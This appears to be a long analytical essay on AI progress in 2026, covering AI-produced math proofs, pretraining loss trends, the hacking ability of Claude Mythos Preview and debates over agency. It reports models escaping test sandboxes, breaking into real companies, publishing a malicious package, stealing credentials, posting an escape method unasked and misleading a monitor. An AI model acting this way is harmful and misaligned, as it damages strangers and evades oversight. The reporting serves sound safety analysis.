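On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a paper. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Of the results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics.

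The most famous result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on its center line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which rules out an eighth of the strip on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had ever imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

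A proof of the hypothesis itself followed within seven weeks. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, ending a search that had lasted more than 160 years. People chose the problem and took part in the work, so the result does not measure what Claude can do alone.

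Another paper in OpenAI's release settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions had stayed open because the obvious strategy required a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula and relies on two other new results from the same release.

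These results are broad within mathematics. Only 21% of the 372 are counterexamples, the kind of result a computer might find by trying many cases. The rest are general proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits the papers with "clever new ideas" and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so the curve wasn't tracking the models' exposure to mathematics in particular.

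A skeptic can still answer that mathematics is a single subject where a program can check answers. LeCun had already granted that language models do well there. But few people expected them to do this well. In 2022, superforecasters thought it very unlikely that an AI would win even an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Olympiad problems are written for school pupils and have known solutions.

### What the results cost

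Leech and colleagues report that each result took, on average, about three hours of the computation that OpenAI sells as ChatGPT Pro. They estimate very roughly that this used 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result cost between $1,100 and $11,000, including the failures. By comparison, less than two years earlier, the o3 preview used 57 million tokens on each ARC puzzle at its most expensive setting. The zeta function result is an exception, because OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure and probably spent far more on it.

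OpenAI has disclosed much less about training. Pachocki gave the loss of the model that began to produce such results, but OpenAI has not published the model's size, its data or the amount of RL it went through. OpenAI has released its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much of the improvement in mathematics came from scale. Scale is very unlikely to be all that changed, since OpenAI credits both pretraining and RL for its public models of the same period.

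### Why the loss began to fall faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, analyzed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

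The loss fell unevenly over the period the first line covers. Most of the drop before 2026 came at the very beginning, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the fall of 2026, the loss went from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate of METR's first line rather than seven times.

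Some of the speed in 2026 may be a delayed effect of earlier research. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI spent 2024 and much of 2025 getting more out of similar base models. Meanwhile, its researchers presumably kept finding ways to improve pretraining. Once the company trained new base models, several years of improvements would have shown up together. Such a catch-up would end when OpenAI had used up those improvements.

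Larger training runs could also explain the drop, and this explanation would support the argument from scaling most. GPT-4.5 shows the effect on a small scale, since it was larger than GPT-4o and had a lower loss. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that chart, no one outside OpenAI can tell whether the company used more computation or got more out of each operation.

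AI itself may have sped up the research. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached that view. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

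The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so the same total penalty gives a higher loss when the text is cut into fewer tokens. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total penalty of 900, the loss is 0.90 for a model that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for one that cuts it into 900. This change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

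The choice of test text is a more serious worry. Raschka cites adjusting the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it gets no better at anything else. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its curve would overstate the general improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact, and the mathematical results support him, since a change of tokenizer wouldn't by itself enable a model to prove theorems. But those results show only that the models improved a great deal, not that pretraining improved seven times as fast.

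### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 research that established scaling laws for language models, so he has no obvious motive to play down scale. His reply to Pachocki nevertheless contains the best evidence that scale did not act alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve. It also falls over time, though each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Kaplan agreed that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection was that it leaves out RL, and he compared models by an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks. oaoage lists these examples:

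| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher on the index, below both reasoning models. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

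*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. RL's exact share is hard to isolate because several things changed at once. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster when companies started using more RL, having models write out their reasoning and spending more computation on each answer, all within a few months. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from RL are less general than the index implies, which supports the skeptics who call them narrow.

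Pachocki can accept all of Kaplan's figures. He argues that other methods harness what pretraining produced, and o3 may have harnessed more of it than GPT-4o did. DeepSeek's failure to get much from RL with smaller base models fits that view. But the figures weaken the case for inferring a model's ability from its loss, or inferring a ceiling on ability from a flat stretch of the curve. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while its models went from mediocre at school mathematics to gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

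Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human. This is a judgment, with no experiment to support it. If they are right, a company could stop improving pretraining now and still build systems that the ceiling claim rules out.

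They also point out that a model could have an infinite loss and still be extremely capable. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss as soon as a Z appears in the test.

### Whether algorithmic progress depends on scale

RL is only part of the argument that scale alone did not produce the new abilities. Pretraining has also become more efficient. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods and data that give the same performance with less computation, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Public estimates of the computation used had usually been too high. Still, $10^{26}$ operations is about 300 times what GPT-3 took, and Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the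 most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

Anson Ho and colleagues tried to measure this progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They put models that had taken different tests on one scale of capability and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given point on it fell by a factor of about six each year. Over three years, that would be a factor of 216. Outside estimates suggest that, up to 2024, leading companies also increased the computation in their largest training runs four- or fivefold a year. On those numbers, algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

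That is a substantial point in the skeptics' favor. Attributing the models of 2026 to scale alone leaves out about half of the cause, and more than half if Kaplan's description of Anthropic holds elsewhere.

The division into two separate causes may be misleading, however. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and text, with at most $10^{19}$ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent.

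Multiplied together, they come to a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year, far less than Ho's six. The two studies measured different things, since Ho and colleagues compared finished models, whose scores also reflect RL and other later training. But Patel and Han give another reason to expect small experiments to miss part of the progress. They think better recipes were probably valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable at all. When engineers enlarge a network or spread its training over more machines, the corrections to its parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and memory can run out. Much research on architecture has gone into solving these problems, and small models gain little from it because they don't have them.

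Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the dependence on scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team removed individual innovations from small models and could account for a factor of less than 10, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several scales, and this comparison accounted for much of the remaining gain.

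The reason lies in how scaling laws work. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $AC^{-a}$ for the old design and as $BC^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is the computation. To match the new design, the old one needs more computation by a factor of

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $M$ is the same at every scale, so a small experiment measures it correctly. If $b$ is larger, $M$ grows with $C$. With $b = 1.2a$, for example, every hundredfold increase in computation makes the new design's advantage about 2.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between transformers and LSTMs, but little sign of one for many other innovations. They attribute most of the gain in efficiency to the switch to the transformer, and say the switch helped this much because companies were also scaling up.

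This matters for the argument about ceilings because the same gain can come from both algorithms and scale. An idea that seems minor in a small experiment can matter enormously with a thousand times the computation. A skeptic who judges today's ideas by their effect on small models could therefore underestimate them, as someone who judged the transformer on 2017 hardware might have.

A shortage of data may be a better reason to expect a limit on scaling. Patel and Han think large models mostly need more text, because they have enough capacity to absorb text of mixed quality and so depend less on careful filtering. The internet is not growing fast enough to supply that text. Companies already train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace human text. If it can replace only a little, they expect the main source of progress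 in pretraining to stall. They have no active reason to believe this will happen, and OpenAI's loss in 2026 shows no sign of it so far.

### Many small ideas

Most of this progress came from routine engineering, not from a theory of intelligence. Engineers filtered web pages better, rearranged the steps inside a layer and adjusted how fast a model learns over the course of training. If a skeptic counts such changes as the new ideas that AI was missing, the ceiling claim still holds, but the arrival of new ideas no longer works as a warning. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster around February 2026, and the public found out in November, when the company chose to publish a chart.

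AI models have now produced hundreds of mathematical proofs that experts had failed to find. Even if dangerous agents still need a decisive new idea, it is therefore less safe to assume that the idea will arrive at the speed of human research. Some of the proofs also needed less originality than their fame suggests. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes) but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Perhaps the obstacles in AI research are similar, and a system that can try thousands of combinations of existing methods will get past many of them.

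Such a system is well suited to improving pretraining, because the loss is an objective score that is easy to measure. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by testing. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He has an interest in saying so, but METR's estimate for Anthropic lends his view some support.

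The capacities that Sutton and LeCun consider missing are harder to search for. A computer can check a proof, and a test set can measure whether a change lowered the loss. Nobody has an equally good score for whether a system has learned from its own experience as a person does, so an automated researcher would have trouble measuring its progress. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by arguing that what AI still lacks is mostly pipelines, experiments and know-how in particular fields. If he is right, the rest is ordinary work, but the proof is weak evidence for his view because mathematics is the field where those things matter least.

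The theorems are also benign. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, and proving them required a model to work for hours on a goal that someone else had set. But Pachocki says that what models can do in cybersecurity changed in the same range of loss, below 0.8.

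## Claude Mythos and hacking skill as a by-product of training

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale, largely because it was so good at breaking into computers. This made it much harder for skeptics to argue that the unexpected abilities produced by AI training were all benign, like a proof about the zeta function or a good answer about how to stack nine eggs.

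To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's developers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. Before Mythos Preview, the best models were good at finding flaws but very bad at exploiting them.

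### Anthropic's results

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

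Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. But Anthropic asked professional security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases their severity rating matched the model's exactly.

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The first two rows come from Carlini and colleagues, and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last two come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used new tests led by university researchers.

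| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (full exploits for 41 browser flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym (working exploits for 898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox result is less impressive than it looks. According to Anthropic, the test left out several of the browser's normal defenses, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

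The gap between the models is modest on CyberGym, where a model only has to make a program crash, but very large on tests that require a complete exploit. A complete exploit takes many steps, so a modest drop in errors per step can produce a jump like this. ExploitBench also scores intermediate stages, and Opus 4.6 had begun to complete some of them without ever reaching the last one. A measure of partial progress would therefore have given only a few months' warning.

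Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan, which included up to $100 million in free use of the model and was meant to let defenders repair their systems before similar models became common. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Calling the model too dangerous to sell could bring the company publicity, but it also meant giving up many customers.

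### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" its hacking skills, which they said "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." The Glasswing announcement also attributes the skills to the model's coding and reasoning.

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train the model to hack, but the training data included public web pages, and many of those discuss software flaws. When the researchers gave the model some old flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. The zero-days couldn't have come from its training data, though, because nobody had written about them. Anthropic hasn't published a list of the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close some of them came to security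 work.

A skill can also be a by-product of training without being a by-product of scale. Progress on Anthropic's capability index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the comparison starts. The company credits specific, undisclosed advances by its human researchers. Much of the jump may therefore come from better algorithms, which makes the case weak evidence about scaling alone. It is more relevant to the ceiling claim's third premise, which concerns ordinary refinements. A skeptic could answer that one of the undisclosed advances was a fundamentally new idea, and nobody outside the company can rule that out.

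Anthropic may have been less surprised by Mythos Preview's hacking skill than its public statements suggest. In March its researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later the company announced Mythos Preview, which was very good at both. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. The March remark was a true statement about the best public model, which can quickly go out of date, and not a forecast about later models.

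### Independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of those exercises tests a skill in isolation. AISI had also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

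AISI's testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. No one was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organizations by itself, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Another outside tester, whose results appear in Anthropic's system card, found that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox.

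Some of these limits didn't last long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10. Since two companies reached a similar level at about the same time, the cause was probably not a discovery that only Anthropic had made.

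### Whether the trend had foretold it

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year ($2^{12/8}$). By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year ($2^{12/4.7}$). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

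AISI couldn't say precisely by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the low computation limit that AISI uses to keep results comparable over the years. AISI also didn't know whether the two models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into a single index and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. On that trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 instead of April, so the surprise was more about timing than about whether models would learn to hack. Forecasters had made the same kind of error in 2025, when they underestimated progress on hacking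 more than on any other test.

The clearest change with Mythos Preview was that a model could now turn flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI is much less sure that it was a leap in finding them. Companies recorded far more serious flaws after April, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and very heavily checked program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than searching an entire program for it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 zero-days.

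### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a further search in August.

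All four began with an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, entered its systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it realized that the target was real. The January case involved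 an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Neither of the first two organizations Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion before being contacted.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It largely withdrew that judgment in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm.

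Experiments with the Mythos 5 run support the new judgment. The researchers restarted the model at various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the original evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier part of the run. Those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real, so the model's commitment to the task had probably distorted how it interpreted the evidence.

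The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran parts of that incident. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, these newer models always said they believed the environment was simulated, which it was, so it's hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

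Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it had done. It couldn't identify a single root cause, and its tests before release had given no warning of anything this serious. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a later system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

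According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain this case.

### Near transfer, human orders and defense

A skeptic can say that hacking is too close to programming to count as a surprising new ability, since an exploit is a program and companies train their models to write programs. This is a fair point about breadth. Writing software is much closer to breaking it than predicting text is to running a business or driving a car, so the case is weak evidence that training produces skills far from what it rewards. Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of combining well-known parts, and they add that most human attackers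 don't invent new techniques either.

Opus 4.6 was already a strong programmer, but it almost never wrote a working exploit. Knowing that programming and hacking are closely related skills would not have let anyone predict when a model would learn to write exploits. This link also makes the problem harder to avoid because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the same improvements make the model better at patching flaws and at exploiting them. A company that wants an excellent programmer may therefore get a capable attacker as well.

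A second answer is that people set the task. Every success in Anthropic's and AISI's tests followed an instruction to attack something. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview wanted anything, but criminals can give instructions too. In the summer's incidents, people set the task but didn't choose the victims. An early version of Mythos Preview also went beyond its instructions. A tester told it to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

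Defenders can use the same skill, and so far they have had better access to it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said it did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks with Mythos Preview and similar models. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they eventually did from earlier tools that search for flaws automatically. But the researchers also expect a rough transition, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had been added to the public catalog of flaws.

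The argument from defense may well be right about the overall effect, but it doesn't show that the ability was benign, because it depends on the right people having the ability first. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The six-month mark passed in November.

### How many flaws attackers used

The skeptic's most concrete evidence comes from records of real attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. This is equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools.

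The falling percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because it fell mainly as the number of published flaws grew. If AI helps defenders publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the percentage halves without making anyone safer from those attackers. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it also supports the skeptic. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in the first half of 2025 and 196 in the first half of 2024. If AI had already made newly published flaws much easier to attack, that number should have risen.

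There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on VulnCheck's count. It counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against ten thousand companies counts the same as a flaw used against one. It also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and the summer's incidents show that organizations can miss a break-in by an AI. Most importantly, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the start, so for most of those six months few attackers could have used a model that good. GPT-5.5 is a partial exception, because it was close to the early version of Mythos Preview in skill, and Epoch AI notes the skeptics' point that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The data justify some calm about the first half of 2026, but they don't show what will happen once many people have such models without safeguards.

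### Dangerous ability and dangerous agency

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was dangerous in the ordinary sense, because someone with little expertise could have used it to do serious damage. The model gained this ability through training that, by Anthropic's account, was aimed at something else. This refutes the reply that AI's unexpected abilities have all been benign.

Dangerous agency also requires persistence, breadth across domains, and conduct that people neither intended nor could easily stop. The incidents had some of these features. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody had intended the break-ins. But the models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and tried only to finish one hacking exercise. Anthropic also stopped them easily, halting all its hacking tests on the day it found transcripts that suggested internet access. However, it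 had failed to notice the earliest incident for six months.

People also supplied the goal in every incident, and whether models pursue goals of their own is a separate question. But a model can pursue an assigned goal recklessly enough to harm strangers. Mythos 5 did so while repeatedly stating that nothing around it was real. One of the monitors Anthropic built afterward would have missed this, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor too.

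None of this required the capacities that skeptics say are missing. Mythos Preview didn't keep learning from experience, as Sutton wants, and it didn't need the physical understanding that LeCun considers essential. Its hacking doesn't refute the ceiling claim, which is about general agents rather than a single skill. But even if that claim is true, it gives no reason to think that a model below the ceiling is safe.

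## Goal-directed behaviour, and whether dangerous agency differs in kind

When Claude models broke into strangers' computers in 2026, they were trying to finish exercises that people had set them. A skeptic can argue that these break-ins, like every other surprise since GPT-3, showed only skill, meaning what a system can do once somebody gives it a goal. Having a goal of its own, keeping it for months and resisting anyone who tries to change it may be a different kind of thing, which more skill would never produce. If so, even many surprising skills would be no evidence about dangerous agency.

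Steven Byrnes and Thane Ruthenis have both argued at length that dangerous agents would come from something other than a larger language model. Neither finds this comforting, because both expect such agents to be developed.

### Byrnes on imitation

Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain. In "Foom & Doom", a pair of essays from 2025, he argues that language models get most of their competence, and most of their good behavior, from imitating people. When a model runs, its predictions of what a person would write become its actions, so it does roughly what a person would do without needing a person's reasons.

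Byrnes thinks the human cortex works differently, using a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. A machine with that algorithm wouldn't need to imitate human text. It would learn from its own experience which plans bring reward, and it would lie if lying worked. People also learn from reward, but evolution gave them social drives, such as caring what others think of them, and Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to build those into a machine.

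Byrnes groups the reasons for expecting a ruthless AI into three arguments, which he calls "directionally valid". Ruthless AIs may outcompete gentler ones, a ruthless aim within one AI may crowd out its other aims, and training may favor ruthlessness because it gets results. The training argument also applies to language models. As more of a model's skill comes from RL and less from imitation, imitation does less to keep the model acting like a human.

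By 2026 Byrnes had added the argument that a language model can't become a continual learner by imitating one. A person keeps changing as she learns a new job, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed after training. He also doubts that developers could turn post-training into real continual learning.

One objection accepts his focus on the brain but places the gap outside the cortex, which may be the part of the brain that language models resemble most. Language models more obviously lack any counterpart to the older regions beneath the cortex, which supply drives and motivation. If that is the difference, a dangerous agent might be a language model with some extra parts, and the third premise of the ceiling claim, that ordinary refinements won't be enough, would be in doubt.

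### Ruthenis on a single limit

In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis made a different argument for a similar conclusion in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He wrote that the systems worth fearing, like people, can privately work out which actions would bring about what they want, and then take them. He agreed with researchers who saw no sign of this ability in language models, but while they concluded that AI is safer than people had feared, he concluded that language models will not become AGI. "You can scale them up 1000x and they're not gonna grow agency", he wrote, provided that developers keep the same training setup.

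Ruthenis thought that the same limit makes these models safe and keeps them from inventing whole new fields of science, so removing it would make them both more capable and more dangerous. He worried that someone might remove it by accident, through a seemingly small change to the architecture that improves the system, and that everyone would go on believing language models are safe even though the reasons for believing it no longer held.

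In a March 2025 essay, "A Bear Case", Ruthenis still expected language models to fall short. He guessed that a different approach would arrive in the 2030s, though he said it might be only a slight tweak to existing models.

Ruthenis's claim that ability and danger share a limit is the easiest part to test, and the events of 2026 cast some doubt on it. AI models have now proved hundreds of theorems that experts couldn't. These proofs may not count, because proving theorems isn't the same as inventing a field. If they do count, either the limit on danger has also been passed or the two limits were always separate. Ruthenis could also fairly answer that RL on written reasoning changed the training setup. His claim about scaling alone would then survive, but he would have to admit that the change came within about a year of his essay and looked like ordinary engineering.

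A commenter on the essay argued that a model too weak to plan anything silently might still plan very well in writing, one step at a time. The commenter put the chance that such a system could automate research at around 15%, and another reader thought it was much higher. People could at least read written plans. But models are also getting better at reasoning silently, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

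None of this settles whether agency differs in kind, partly because "agency" covers several things. A dangerous agent would have to complete long tasks, pursue the same goals in different settings and keep learning. It would probably also protect itself or its goals from change. Researchers can look for each separately.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, some lasting seconds and others many hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of this form, where $t$ is the time a person needs:

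$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is 10 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the model completes 50% of 10-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. The hours measure how difficult the task is for a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

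| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
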